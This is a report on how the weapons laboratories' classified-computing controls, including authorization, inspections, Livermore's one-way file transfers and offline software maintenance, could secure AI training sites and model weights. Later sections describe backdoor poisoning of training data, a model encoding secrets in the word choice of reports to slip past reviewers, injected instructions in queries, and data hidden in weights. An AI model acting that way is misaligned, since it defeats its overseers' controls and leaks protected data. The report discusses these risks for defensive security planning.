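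Next, the laboratory describes every control in a system security plan. A new machine can inherit many controls from its surroundings. El Capitan joined a network that already had guards, user accounts and monitoring, so its plan could presumably refer to descriptions that an official had already approved. An AI developer on a new site would have no controls to inherit, so it would have to document and test all of them, starting with the perimeter fence.

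Assessors then check whether the controls work by reading configuration files, interviewing administrators and trying actions that the system should block. The laboratory fixes what it can and lists the remaining weaknesses in a plan with deadlines. DOE's order also requires penetration tests on applicable systems, in which hired experts try to break in. It calls for frequent exercises between an attacking and a defending team, with the results sent to the official who authorizes the system.

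That official reviews the plan, the test results and the list of unfixed weaknesses. The official can refuse, approve the system outright, or approve it with conditions and a deadline for meeting them.

After approval, the laboratory has to keep monitoring the system. Staff record what normal network traffic looks like so they can notice anything unusual. On an AI cluster, this would work better at the boundary than inside. The training software copies terabytes between chips and storage all day, so a thief's copy of the weights might not stand out until it left the cluster.

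Authorizations expire. Under DOE's order, an official can extend one by up to a year, and only for reasons such as replacing major equipment or preparing to retire the system. The official also decides whether a significant change requires a new authorization. Needing one for each expansion could be a serious obstacle for a developer that adds a hall of computers every few weeks. NIST's framework allows an alternative called type authorization, in which an official approves a standard design once and the operator can install it repeatedly. The developer would then only have to show that each new hall matched the approved design and that its surroundings were secure.

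### Who signs for a contractor's laboratory

Private contractors run all three weapons laboratories. Their employees write the security plan, operate the controls and appoint a security officer for each system, but every authorizing official must be a federal employee, usually in the NNSA field office at the laboratory. A system for the most closely held intelligence information needs approval from DOE's intelligence office instead.

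Under the Department of Energy's order, the authorizing official needs relevant experience, special training within 60 days of appointment, and a refresher course every year. The department's chief information security officer keeps a register of these officials. Each official is personally accountable for keeping the risk at an acceptable level, so after a failure it should be possible to establish who accepted which weakness.

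NNSA's authorizing officials answer to the head of the agency that needs the simulations, which limits their independence. They also grant waivers from security rules. An official responsible only for security would have little to lose by always refusing, which is a reason to keep these decisions inside the agency. But when an important machine is late, an official inside the agency is under pressure to accept a weakness that an outsider would reject. The laboratories' other inspectors are therefore an important check on the decision.

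### Guards, clearances and stray signals

Much of the protection is outside the computer. A laboratory does its classified work in a limited area, where guards or automatic gates check that each person has the right clearance. If classified material is left out unattended, as it is on a computer that runs overnight, it must be in what DOE calls a vault-type room, which has a combination lock and an approved alarm system.

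ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025) describes a reporter's visit to El Capitan for its dedication in January 2025. Livermore validated his information in advance, issued him a badge and escorted him. A phone has a camera, microphone, storage and radio, so one in the wrong room could defeat an air gap. Visitors normally leave their electronics at a drop area before going in, but staff let him keep his phone and take photographs. El Capitan was still two months from moving to the classified network.

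A clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information, but they also need a work-related reason, known as need-to-know. On a shared machine, administrators enforce this with groups and file permissions, so two people with Q clearances may be unable to open each other's files. People need further approval to see weapon data in special categories called Sigmas. An AI developer could use the same principle to let researchers run a model without being able to copy its weights, since very few people need to handle the weights file itself.

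At each login, users must also acknowledge a warning that the government may monitor, record and search anything they do on the system. DOE requires continuous monitoring of users and a program to identify insider threats.

Screens, cables and processors give off weak radio signals, and an eavesdropper with a sensitive receiver can sometimes reconstruct data from them. The government calls both the problem and the measures against it TEMPEST. Typical measures are metal shielding, distance from public areas, and separate wiring for classified and unclassified equipment. The detailed limits are secret. If a laboratory can't remove a risk of this kind, DOE requires the responsible authority to accept it in writing.

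An eavesdropper would find it extremely difficult to recover model weights from the combined radio noise of thousands of processors. Signals from an administrator's screen or keyboard are a more realistic target. Someone monitoring the electricity supply could also tell when a training run started, paused or failed from the large swings in demand.

The cost of these measures depends more on the number of people and entrances than on the number of chips. A very large AI site could therefore spend less per megawatt on them than Livermore does. But it would need many more technicians, and each would need a clearance or an escort and would have to leave their phone outside.

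### The outside inspectors

Three bodies inspect security at the laboratories from outside their management. All three have broad powers, but they differ in whom they report to and how much they publish.

| Inspector | Reports to | What it may inspect | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE's Inspector General | The Secretary of Energy and Congress | Any DOE program or contractor | Most unclassified reports, often without site names; for classified ones, often only a title or summary |
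| DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments | The Secretary of Energy | Safety and security at DOE sites, including classified systems | Many safety reports and penalty notices, but very little on cybersecurity |
| GAO | Congress | Nearly any federal program | Most reports in full, and edited versions of some restricted ones |

Federal law requires an independent evaluation of each agency's information security every year. The Inspector General evaluates DOE's unclassified systems, but the law lets the head of an agency choose who evaluates its national security systems. At DOE, that has generally been the Office of Enterprise Assessments, which publishes the least about cybersecurity. The office also investigates contractors that mishandle classified information, and DOE can fine them under the Atomic Energy Act.

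The June 2026 memorandum also makes the White House's budget office responsible for overseeing compliance at civilian agencies, which for this purpose include DOE. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can examine an agency's national security systems for weaknesses after notifying its chief information officer. The director can also respond to a serious threat by issuing an emergency directive about how an agency operates a system.

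### GAO's 2022 review and what followed

The fullest recent public review is GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), which covered NNSA and the seven contractors that ran its sites. GAO compared their documents with federal requirements and interviewed officials to check for six basic practices, including assigning responsibility for risk, keeping policies up to date, and having a strategy for continuous monitoring.

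| Type of system | Examples | GAO's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional IT | Computers for weapons design | NNSA fully followed four of the six practices; its contractors fully followed three |
| Operational technology | Factory equipment and building controls | NNSA fully followed none of the six |
| Nuclear weapons IT | Electronics in weapons or in contact with them | NNSA followed most of the practices but had no strategy for managing risk |

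Supercomputers for weapons design belong to the first group, which was in fairly good order. But the pumps, fans and switchgear that keep them running are operational technology, where GAO found the largest gaps. An attacker who couldn't reach the classified network might still stop the machine by interfering with its cooling. An AI site would have the same weakness on a larger scale.

GAO also found that three of the seven contractors did not think they had to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, although NNSA's directive required it. GAO made nine recommendations, and NNSA agreed with all of them.

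NNSA was slow to carry out GAO's recommendations. Six of the nine depended at least partly on a new edition of NNSA's 2017 cybersecurity directive, which NNSA first promised for April 2023, then October 2023, and then December 2024. In May 2023, GAO noted that NNSA had not fully carried out any of the nine. By the summer of 2024, GAO had closed three, after NNSA estimated the resources it needed for operational technology, wrote a risk strategy for nuclear weapons IT, and clarified how it would judge contractors' oversight of subcontractors.

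The new directive came out in September 2024, two years after the review, and the Department of Energy (2025) added it to the Los Alamos contract in early 2025. That April, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) credited DOE with issuing a revised cybersecurity policy, probably this one.

All nine recommendations now appear to be closed. The Department of Energy's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting* lists every recommendation to DOE that GAO considered open on 1 October 2025, and none are from the 2022 review. DOE also states that GAO did not close any recommendations to the department as unimplemented in the preceding fiscal year. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (July 2026) counted 270 open recommendations to DOE, but NNSA's cybersecurity was not among the three areas it highlighted.

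This is good evidence that NNSA now has the policies GAO asked for, but weaker evidence that the systems are secure. GAO studied management practices and did not try to break into the systems, so it didn't test whether a laboratory with a complete monitoring strategy would detect an intruder.

### Other recent inspections

The Inspector General's August 2025 report examined DOE's unclassified cybersecurity program at 29 locations, including NNSA sites, between January 2024 and May 2025. According to Exchange Monitor's *Inspector General says NNSA fixed some weaknesses in unclassified cyber program*, the sites had done enough to close 19 of the 63 recommendations from 2024. The 44 that remained open concerned basic matters such as who has access to which systems, how staff configure computers, and security training. One cause was that some sites had not fully developed their policies.

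These were unclassified systems, so the results don't show how well the laboratories protect machines like El Capitan. But the same contractors run both the unclassified and classified systems, and software reaches the classified network from the unclassified one. Poor control over access or configuration on the unclassified side could let an attacker tamper with files before they cross.

GAO reviewed DOE's insider threat program in 2023 and found that seven required measures were still missing more than eight years after DOE had set up the program. DOE issued a new order on insider threats in December 2024, which GAO counted as progress. But in October 2025 GAO still considered four of its recommendations open, although DOE regarded its work on all four as finished. Insiders are one of the few remaining ways into an air-gapped system, so this delay is at least as worrying as the one over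 the cybersecurity directive.

The same disagreement exists over a 2021 GAO review of how NNSA buys supercomputers. DOE reported that it had completed both open recommendations by June 2025, but GAO had not closed them by October. An inspector should therefore verify a repair before closing the finding, rather than rely on the agency's own report.

### What the public cannot see

The published inspections mostly cover policies, management or unclassified systems, and none of those described above includes the results of an attempted break-in on a classified supercomputer. The Office of Enterprise Assessments may well have run such tests, but outsiders cannot learn how often the attackers succeeded or how quickly the laboratory fixed the weaknesses.

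This secrecy makes sense because a list of unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker. GAO sometimes publishes an edited version of a restricted report. For example, DOE's list of open recommendations includes a restricted GAO report on supply-chain risks, and GAO also released a public version that omits the details agencies considered sensitive. For many classified reports, the public gets only a title or a short summary.

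As a result, nobody outside the government can calculate a failure rate for the laboratories' controls. Some losses of classified data have become public, but successful thefts may have gone unnoticed or stayed secret. The laboratories' long experience shows that they can operate large computers under these rules, but not how often a capable attacker would get past the controls.

### A private developer's position

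A private AI developer in the United States does not need a federal official's approval to train a model on its own data. Its executives decide how much security is enough, and they also bear the consequences of any delay. But if the developer ran a national security system for the government, it would need an authorization, and the NSA's emergency directives would cover the system even though a company operated it.

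A developer could set up a similar process voluntarily by appointing an authorizing official outside the training team and refusing to start a run without that person's signature. The main weakness is that the developer could overrule or replace the official. An outside inspector with a contractual right to test the site and report to the board would help, but only a legal requirement would prevent the developer from ending the arrangement.

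The laboratories' process would also need changes to cover the risks of AI. Ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability mainly describe what could happen to the data. They don't directly measure what a model might do with its access during training. DOE's order does require that programs, like users, have only the privileges they need, and a developer could apply this directly to an AI agent. The developer would still need to assess separately what harm the agent could do within those privileges.

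A weapons code does much the same thing throughout its authorization, but a model becomes more capable as it trains. An official who approved a training run at the start would be accepting the risk of a system that did not exist yet. The developer should therefore require new approvals during the run, for example when the model reaches a set level in tests or before it gets access to a command line.

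A developer could also publish more than the laboratories do, such as the number of inspections, the number of serious findings and the average time to fix them. These figures would be of little use to an attacker, and outsiders could use them to judge whether security was improving.

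## Moving files in and out

Livermore moves files between its open and classified networks through its File Interchange Service (FIS). A file going in usually crosses an electronic one-way link in 10 to 15 minutes. Two trained reviewers must read a file before it can come out, and an operator then carries it across on tape. For a developer with terabytes of model weights, this review would limit transfers much more than the speed of the link.

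### Sending a file in

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's published user manual for the service describes four FIS servers: one in each of the two open zones, one on the SCF, and one on iSNSI, a separate classified network with its own cluster. Users must already have an account on at least one open and one classified machine. A computer coordinator approves their request, and permission to send files in does not expire.

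1. The user logs in to the FIS server on the open side, typically with a one-time code from a security token, and copies the file into a directory named TO.
2. Within five minutes, FIS collects the waiting files and queues them as a batch.
3. The batch crosses the one-way link to the server on the SCF, which puts each file in its owner's FROM directory.
4. The user logs in to that server with a classified-side password and copies the file to a classified machine. After several days, FIS deletes anything left behind.

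Livermore assigns people who have access only to the Collaboration Zone to one open-side server and people with access to the Restricted Zone to the other, and nobody may have an account on both. Neither server accepts connections from outside the laboratory, even over a VPN (an encrypted connection into its network). Users can transfer files but can't open a command line on the servers, which limits what an intruder could do. The request form, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)*, prohibits transfers from iSNSI to the SCF, although both networks are classified.

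Single files have no size limit, but the one-way system has a capacity of 1 TB and the tape system 3 TB. An older bulletin from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set limits of 10 GB per file and 20 GB per submission, and announced that the one-way link was replacing tape as the standard way in. Tape is still available for very large one-time transfers into the SCF, which generally take up to four hours. When the laboratory added a one-way link into iSNSI, it again kept tape as the only way out.

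### How a one-way link works

An ordinary network connection carries data both ways, even when someone only downloads a file. The receiving computer confirms which pieces have arrived, and the sender resends any that are missing. Malicious software on a classified computer could hide secrets in those confirmations.

Curt Nilsen, an engineer at Sandia, built an early one-way link for arms-control monitoring. His patent *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer*, filed in 1996, describes a light-emitting diode on the open computer and a light detector on the classified one, with air or optical fibre between them. Because the classified computer has nothing that can send light, an attacker who took over both computers still couldn't send data back over the link.

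Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* reports that a later version ran at 155 megabits a second and that Sandia licensed the technology to Owl Computing Technologies. Livermore calls its own link OWL, short for One Way Link, but the manual does not name the manufacturer.

Security staff initially objected to one-way links. Lovato and Miller recall in *The Saga of the One-Way Wire* that when they discussed one for a US Navy computing center, the usual response was "You can't do that!" The objection has some basis, because a classified network with a one-way link is still connected to a less trusted network and, strictly speaking, no longer has an air gap. Attacks can enter through the link, although secrets cannot leave through it.

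The missing return path also means that the classified computer can't acknowledge what it receives, so the sender never learns whether a file arrived intact. Nilsen's patent suggests several ways around this:

- The sender transmits everything at least twice, whether or not there was an error.
- It attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, so the receiver can detect damage.
- It regularly sends a list of recent files, so the receiver can notice if one is missing.
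- If both copies contain errors, the classified computer sounds an alarm. The sender keeps copies of recent files, so an operator can quickly send one again.

Sending a large file twice works only if the receiver checks small pieces separately. Suppose the link gets one bit in a trillion wrong. A 2 TB file has 16 trillion bits, so each copy would contain about 16 errors, and neither would be usable as a whole. But if the sender divides the file into 2 million blocks of 1 MB, each with its own checksum, the receiver can take each block from whichever copy has that block intact. The chance that at least one block has errors in both copies is then only about 1 in 8,000.

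That calculation assumes errors are independent, but a receiver may lose data because its memory fills up, and this could easily affect both copies. The receiver can't signal the sender to pause, so the sender has to transmit slowly enough to leave a margin.

Livermore's users get no notice when a file arrives over the link, so the older bulletin told them to call the help desk if a file had not appeared after 15 minutes.

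### Getting a file out

Most people on the classified network are not allowed to send anything out. Those who need to must state what kinds of files they will move, get approval from their division leader or department head, and renew it every year. Their organization assigns them to a pool of derivative classifiers, who are trained to decide whether a document contains classified information. Only a classifier from that pool, who should know the subject, can review their files.

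A guide by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes the review:

1. The user copies the file to the classified tape server and tells a classifier in the pool that it is waiting.
2. The classifier moves the file to a review area that the user can't reach, so the user can't change it during the review.
3. The classifier copies it to another classified machine and reads it there. A second classifier then confirms the decision.
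4. If the file fails, FIS deletes it and overwrites the space it occupied. If it passes, FIS moves the original to a collection area.
5. Operators write the approved files to tape and carry the tape to the open side, usually within one to two hours of approval.
6. The user collects the file from the open tape server.

Some departments require one reviewer to check the technical content and another to do a general review. Livermore's computing center, for example, expects an administrator who knows the system to review system data before a routine second review.

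Only text files may leave by this route, and classifiers must reject any binary file, which stores raw data instead of readable characters. Text can also hold encoded data, but a page of meaningless characters would stand out.

Images and movies go through a separate process with designated reviewers. Users arrange it through the help desk, and the public manual gives no details. These files are harder to check because a picture can reveal the shape of a component, and tiny changes in the picture's colors can hide data. A ten-minute movie at 24 frames a second has 14,400 frames, so spending even one second on each would take a reviewer four hours.

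Approval only lets a file move to the open network. Authors need another review before they release it outside the laboratory.

### Which check addresses which threat

Every FIS user may send files in, but only a few may send them out, because the risks differ. The main risk with incoming files is to integrity, since they may contain malicious code or false data, while the main risk with outgoing files is to secrecy.

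Australia's government rules, in *Data transfers* (2026), make a similar division between imports and exports. Staff must scan imported files for malicious content. For exports from Secret and Top Secret systems, an approved person or service must review each file and sign it digitally. Further checks then confirm the signature and search the text for keywords. The rules also require a full check of these systems' transfer logs at least once a month.

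| Check | Direction | Protects against | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | In | Known malicious programs | New malware and poisoned data |
| Supplier's digital signature | In | Changes after signing | Changes before signing |
| One-way link | In | Secrets leaving over the same connection | Anything harmful in the incoming file |
| Review by two classifiers | Out | Secrets that a person can recognize | Data hidden in wording or layout |
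| Text-only rule | Out | Data hidden in complex file formats | Data hidden in ordinary text |
| Keyword search | Out | Marked documents and obvious terms | Secrets in other words |
| Transfer logs | Both | Repeated misuse | A theft, until someone reads the log |

Livermore's published inbound checks are weaker than Australia's. The manual makes each user responsible for guarding against viruses and other malicious code and does not mention an automatic scan. The laboratory may run one without telling users, but a developer should not assume a one-way link includes a scan. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also warns against treating a boundary like this as a single device that removes the risk.

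The risks can also combine. Malicious code that enters in a software package could add secrets to a file that an honest user is about to send out. None of these checks stops someone who bypasses FIS by copying files to a removable drive.

Poisoned data is a bigger problem for AI developers than for the weapons laboratories. An attacker might publish text that makes any model trained on it behave in a particular way when its input contains a certain phrase. The text contains no program, so a malware scan wouldn't detect it. Physicists can check much of a weapons code's outside data against experiments, but an AI developer brings in trillions of words written by strangers, and poisoned text would pass through a one-way link with the rest. Isolation therefore gives almost no protection against this attack. The developer has to record where its data came from, filter it, and test the finished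 model for strange behavior, just as it would on an open network.

### How long the transfers take

Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters (weights), each stored in two bytes. The file is 2 TB, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Sending it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

The table adds the 27 TB of training text estimated earlier for a GPT-4-sized run and a day's logs from a cluster of 100,000 processors, assuming each processor writes 1 MB of text. The slowest column uses the speed of Sandia's early link. All the times assume that the link runs at full speed and sends each file once. The logs would need an outbound link, which Livermore does not offer.

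| Data | Size | 155 Mb/s | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, in | 2 TB | 29 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| Training text, in | 27 TB | 16 days | 2.5 days | 6 hours |
| One day's logs, out | 100 GB | 86 minutes | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |

Even the slowest of these times is short compared with a training run that lasts months. Storage on Livermore's FIS servers would be a more immediate problem. The model is twice as large as the one-way system can hold, so the user would have to split it or use tape, and the training text would fill the tape system at least nine times. Larger servers would solve this cheaply.

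A developer could also carry the data in on drives. Los Alamos has already taken in the weights of OpenAI's models for its classified machine Venado. Nilsen points out that a disk that has been in a classified computer becomes classified and can't go back into an open one. Moving 27 TB this way would mean giving up a few drives, a trivial cost for a site with billions of dollars' worth of chips.

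Human review is far slower. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress on government secrecy, estimated that one full-time employee could review ten four-drawer filing cabinets of text a year. It equated a petabyte with 20 million cabinets, so one employee could review 500 MB a year, and reviewing a petabyte in a year would take two million employees.

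At that rate, a single day's logs from the example would take 200 person-years to review. Keeping up with them would take 73,000 full-time reviewers, or twice as many if a second person had to confirm each decision. The Board's estimate is crude and concerns the release of old government records, but it already implies that each reviewer reads about 380,000 words a day, 220 days a year, which is faster than most people can read.

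The practical answer is to send out much less data. A daily summary with one 50-byte line per minute is 72 KB, which a reviewer could read in about 15 minutes at the Board's pace. It could show whether the run was going well and how many chips had failed. A manufacturer trying to trace a rare fault would need the detailed logs, which would have to stay inside and be read there by engineers with permission.

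Software could do more of the reviewing, especially for logs. A program could accept only lines in a fixed format, with each number inside an expected range, and people could review the program once instead of reading every file. Australia's rules allow an approved service to authorize exports. Software that judges free text is less proven. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes work on using AI to review classified records as still mainly pilots and tests, although the CIA has demonstrated several tools that it uses to speed up parts of the process.

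### How well this suits AI training

A slow process for moving files out suits a project whose model weights stay on the isolated network. Researchers on the open side need conclusions, charts and short tables, all of which a person can check. The weights of the models that Los Alamos plans to train on Mission could stay inside, because the models' users would also be on the classified network.

The slow pace of review also protects the weights. Even if a thief encoded them as harmless-looking reports, one reviewer working at the Board's rate would need 4,000 years to approve 2 TB of text. A developer could get the same protection by capping the total amount of data that can leave each day, whatever the reviewers decide.

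A volume limit gives training methods much less protection. A few lines of text could describe an important improvement, and an insider could hide them in a report of normal length. Reviewers would need written guidance from the developer on which methods are secret.

Livermore's classifiers look for secrets that a person put into a file, usually by mistake. If the model helps write the reports, it could try to get information out by encoding it in its choice of words, and the reports would still read normally to reviewers. Having people write outgoing reports in their own words would remove much of this hidden content but slow the process down.

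The laboratories' procedures for moving files are a poor match for serving an AI model to the public, because either the weights have to leave the isolated site, or customers' queries have to enter it and the answers have to come out. If customers received 100 million answers a day, averaging 2 KB each, the total of 200 GB would take only 27 minutes to send at 1 gigabit a second. But reviewing the answers would take about 146,000 people, not counting any second check, and the answers would arrive too late for most uses.

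The developer could replace the reviewers with an automatic filter and use one link for queries and another for answers. Together, these one-way links would make a two-way connection. An attacker could send instructions in with a query and receive stolen data in the answer, unless the filter caught the attempt. The site would then depend on software to keep its secrets, as an ordinary company does.

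Copying the finished weights to the customer-facing data centers would be simpler. The isolated site would then protect the training methods, experiments and unreleased models, but it would protect a released model only until its release. That protection is still useful if staff spend months training and testing a model inside, though how useful depends on how soon the developer releases its best models.

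### Why nobody can read a weights file

Livermore's ordinary rules would not let a weights file leave, because it is binary. Even with a special exception, reviewers could not judge its contents. In a report, each sentence has a meaning that a classifier can compare with written guidance. A weights file is a list of numbers such as 0.0127 and −0.0031, which mean nothing individually, because the model's knowledge comes from how billions of them combine. A reviewer who read every number would still not know what the model had learned, and reading a trillion of them at one a second would take about 32,000 years.

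The file can contain training data. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of small language models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and so can only be memorized. The amount the models stored stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits across earlier studies. At 3.6 bits, a model with 1 trillion parameters could hold 450 GB, or about a sixtieth of the 27 TB training set.

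That figure is an upper limit, and the largest model that Morris and colleagues tested had only 1.5 billion parameters. They also found that models given more text than they could memorize began to learn general patterns instead. But a small share of a very large training set can include whole documents. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) showed that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from its first few words. Most of the models in that study had not memorized most of the 200 books tested.

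A reviewer can test a model by giving it the start of a secret document and checking whether it continues correctly. A correct continuation shows that the weights contain the document. A failed test doesn't rule this out, because a different prompt might still work and nobody can try them all. A laboratory that trains a model on Restricted Data should therefore treat the weights as permanently classified.

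Someone could also hide data in the file on purpose. *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can have little effect on a model's accuracy, and that cleaning a file is certain to remove hidden data only from the bits it overwrites.

A commercial developer that trains on public text has less reason to worry about what the model memorized, because the secret is the weights. It mainly needs to ensure that only the approved file leaves and that it goes to the right place. When testing ends, staff could calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Two officials outside the training team could sign the hash, and the exit computer could refuse any file that doesn't match. Encryption would then prevent anyone but the receiving data center from opening the file. These steps would stop someone from swapping the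 file after approval, but the officials still couldn't read the file they were approving.

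## Maintaining software and running jobs without the internet

El Capitan is the first of the ASC program's leading machines to run an operating system that the laboratories maintain themselves. On an ordinary computer, most upkeep happens over the internet. The operating system downloads patches, programmers fetch libraries with a single command, and some licensed programs contact their vendor before they start. On a classified machine, local staff have to bring in every package, patch and license and keep them working together. Livermore manages this with a small team because it reuses public software and can prepare most of it on its open networks. An AI developer could handle most of its own software the same way, but would get help from outside companies more slowly.

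### The software on El Capitan

| Layer | What it does | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| TOSS | Operating system for every node, with drivers and management tools | Livermore, starting from Red Hat Enterprise Linux |
| Cray Programming Environment | Compilers, and libraries for graphics processors and messages between nodes | HPE |
| TCE | More compilers and tools, with fixes for common problems | Livermore |
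| Flux | Decides when and where each job runs | Livermore |
| Spindle | Helps large jobs start quickly | Livermore |
| Spack | Builds scientific packages and everything they depend on | Livermore and outside contributors |

TOSS is mostly Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a commercial Linux. *The Tri-Lab Operating System Stack on Cray EX Supercomputers* (D'Hooge and Bertsch, 2023) counts about 150 additions, such as network drivers, file systems and tools for controlling thousands of nodes at once. Livermore leaves nearly all of Red Hat's packages unmodified, so Red Hat's engineers fix most of the bugs. Livermore names only three people on the core TOSS team, although other groups and laboratories contribute.

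The three laboratories created TOSS for a shared purchase of commodity clusters in 2007, so that users and administrators would find the same system at every site. They also had trouble with manufacturers' software, which tends to stagnate over a machine's lifetime, according to León, D'Hooge and colleagues in *TOSS-2020*. These reasons mattered more than isolation, so much of the work on TOSS would be needed on an open network too.

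El Capitan's purchase terms required it to be able to run TOSS, but LLNL recalls that getting HPE to run it the way the lab wanted was a challenge. Livermore had to repackage early firmware so that its usual update process would work, and HPE's public driver code lagged behind releases of its network software. Livermore and HPE engineers also installed TOSS on some of El Capitan's supporting systems at HPE's factory. They ran diagnostics there and again after delivery, which helps show whether a fault arose in transit. An AI developer could ask its manufacturer to allow the same factory installation and testing.

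Flux has to assign storage as well as processors, because El Capitan has groups of fast drives close to its nodes. LeGendre and Bertsch report that Flux's developers scaled it to handle both very large jobs and large numbers of jobs, and an AI developer would need both. Spindle would help AI jobs too, because Python programs can open thousands of small files as they start.

### Installing a package from a local mirror

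For each package, Spack has a recipe that lists where to get the source code, which other packages the software needs and how to compile it. In Spack's *Mirrors and Binary Caches Tutorial*, a user requests MACSio, which tests storage, and SCR, which saves checkpoints. Together they need 74 other packages, including the program that unpacks archives. If any of these is missing on an isolated machine, the installation can fail.

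The solution is a mirror, a folder containing the source code of every package needed. Installing SCR would take six steps, based on the tutorial, Spack's *Mirrors (mirrors.yaml)* and Spack's *Bootstrapping*:

1. On a connected machine, the user creates an environment, which is a list of wanted packages, with `spack env create ckpt` and `spack env activate ckpt`. The commands `spack add scr` and `spack concretize` then choose an exact version of everything SCR needs and record the choices in a file named `spack.lock`.
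2. The command `spack mirror create -d ~/mirror --all` downloads all the source code and checks it against known checksums.
3. Spack needs a few programs of its own before it can work. The command `spack bootstrap mirror --binary-packages ~/bootstrap` collects them in a second folder.
4. The user sends both folders, `spack.lock`, Spack itself and its recipes across the one-way link.
5. On the isolated machine, `spack mirror add local file:///opt/mirror` tells Spack where the source code is. Step 3 also prints a few commands for registering the second folder.
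6. The user recreates the environment with `spack env create ckpt spack.lock`, activates it and runs `spack install`. Spack takes each package from the mirror and compiles it.

The `--all` option is easy to overlook, but when the tutorial's user leaves it out and names only SCR, Spack copies SCR's source code and none of the packages it depends on. Different versions of Spack can also cause trouble, so *Using spack*, from France's atomic energy commission (CEA), tells users to check first that both machines have the same version.

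The choices in `spack.lock` also depend on the processor and compilers, so the connected machine should resemble the isolated one. At Livermore, a user can prepare an environment on Tuolumne, the unclassified twin of El Capitan, and expect it to work on El Capitan if both machines have the same system software.

Compiling dozens of packages is slow, so Spack can also store compiled packages in a build cache. Once one person has compiled a package, others can install it without compiling it again, as Spack's *Build Caches* describes. Staff can sign the compiled packages so that the isolated machine can detect later changes.

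Los Alamos has automated much of this work with a tool, documented in *Spack Deployments*, that downloads Spack, makes the mirrors and builds the packages for a particular machine. By default, it builds everything a program depends on but not the program itself. A team could therefore prepare the public packages separately and add its classified code later. An AI developer could do the same with its private training code.

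Some packages still fail because they download more files during installation, or even on first use, and Spack's mirrors do not include these files. In *Using Spack on an "air-gapped" system at the labs*, a discussion started by Wilke (2019), one contributor gave the example of NextFlow, a program for managing scientific jobs, which installed only a small starter and downloaded the rest on its first run. Staff need to test packages with the network disconnected to find such problems before moving the packages to the isolated system.

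Approval can take much longer than the transfer. Wilke wanted to use Spack on restricted systems, including one at Livermore, and guessed that approval for a first mirror could take "a week or a month". He expected a small weekly update to take only a few hours, as long as reviewers didn't have to approve the whole mirror again. Todd Gamblin, Spack's original developer, suggested keeping the mirror under version control to record which files had already been transferred. Wilke's times are one user's estimates from seven years ago, and Livermore's published manual for file transfers doesn't describe such a review for incoming files. But sending only the changes would suit any site that reviews what it imports.

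### From a public patch to the classified machine

LLNL releases bug and security fixes for TOSS every month, as the rules for NNSA's classified Enterprise Secure Network require. It gives no separate schedule for classified machines. A routine patch goes through these steps:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Red Hat publishes a fix | Start |
| Livermore includes it in the next monthly release | Up to a month, or about two weeks on average |
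| Livermore tests the release with a set of sample jobs | No published figure |
| The release crosses the one-way link | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Each compute node restarts with the new software | After its current job ends |

If testing and scheduling take up to two weeks, a routine fix would arrive between a few days and about six weeks after Red Hat publishes it. The link accounts for almost none of that time. Livermore may release urgent fixes sooner.

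Cloud companies can release patches more quickly. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) describes a flaw in Slurm, a scheduler also included in TOSS, which could crash nodes. Google had a patched system image ready on 5 September and published its bulletin two days later. Customers still had to rebuild their nodes with it, so a connected cluster with inattentive administrators could remain vulnerable for longer than Livermore's.

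Livermore can install an update without stopping the whole cluster. Most nodes load the operating system over the network when they start, so updating one only takes a restart. *Further Automate Planned Cluster Maintenance to Minimize System Downtime during Maintenance Windows* (Springmeyer, 2016) describes the first use of this method, on a cluster named Jade. Running jobs finished, and new jobs started on the updated software. This took no staff time, while the previous method took four hours of it and began by killing every job.

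During the update, at least half of the servers that supply the operating system stay up, and no more than a quarter of the nodes that connect the cluster to other networks restart at the same time. A compute node returns to service only if it passes its diagnostics.

A long training run that used every node would interfere with this method by keeping the whole machine on the old software until it finished. The developer would have to stop the run at a checkpoint, restart the nodes and resume. If that took an hour each month, it would use about 0.14% of the machine's time, so there is little reason to postpone patches for a run.

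The air gap makes some patches less urgent, because an attacker on the internet can't directly reach the flaws they fix. Flaws that give an ordinary user an administrator's powers are still dangerous, since the user is already inside. They would be especially dangerous on a machine where an AI model runs programs it has written, and a developer should install patches for them within days.

TOSS also has to meet a written security standard. Livermore developed the standard for TOSS 4 with the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which publishes such standards for military systems. One rule requires a release that still receives security patches, according to STIG Viewer's *TOSS must be a vendor-supported release* (2026). STIG Viewer also lists a rule against installing a patch without first verifying its digital signature. Livermore signs every TOSS package, so a classified machine can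 check where each one came from.

The TOSS 4 security guide took two years to write and publish, although Livermore started from an existing one for Red Hat. *Development of the TOSS 4 STIG* (Lee, 2023) recounts that Livermore contacted DISA in December 2020 and then sent it a spreadsheet of drafts every two weeks for review. DISA first published the guide in June 2022 on a restricted website that Livermore's own team couldn't open. Public release took another six months because DISA wanted the consent of Livermore's authorizing official.

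### When suppliers change their products

New hardware can force a change of operating system. In March 2026, Gonsiorowski told users that Lynx required TOSS 5, while Livermore was still investigating what the new version would affect. Lynx has a faster Cornelis network than the laboratory's earlier clusters and twice as much memory per node as the similar Dane cluster. Livermore had planned to start work on TOSS 5 in May 2023, and it dates version 5.2 to November 2025.

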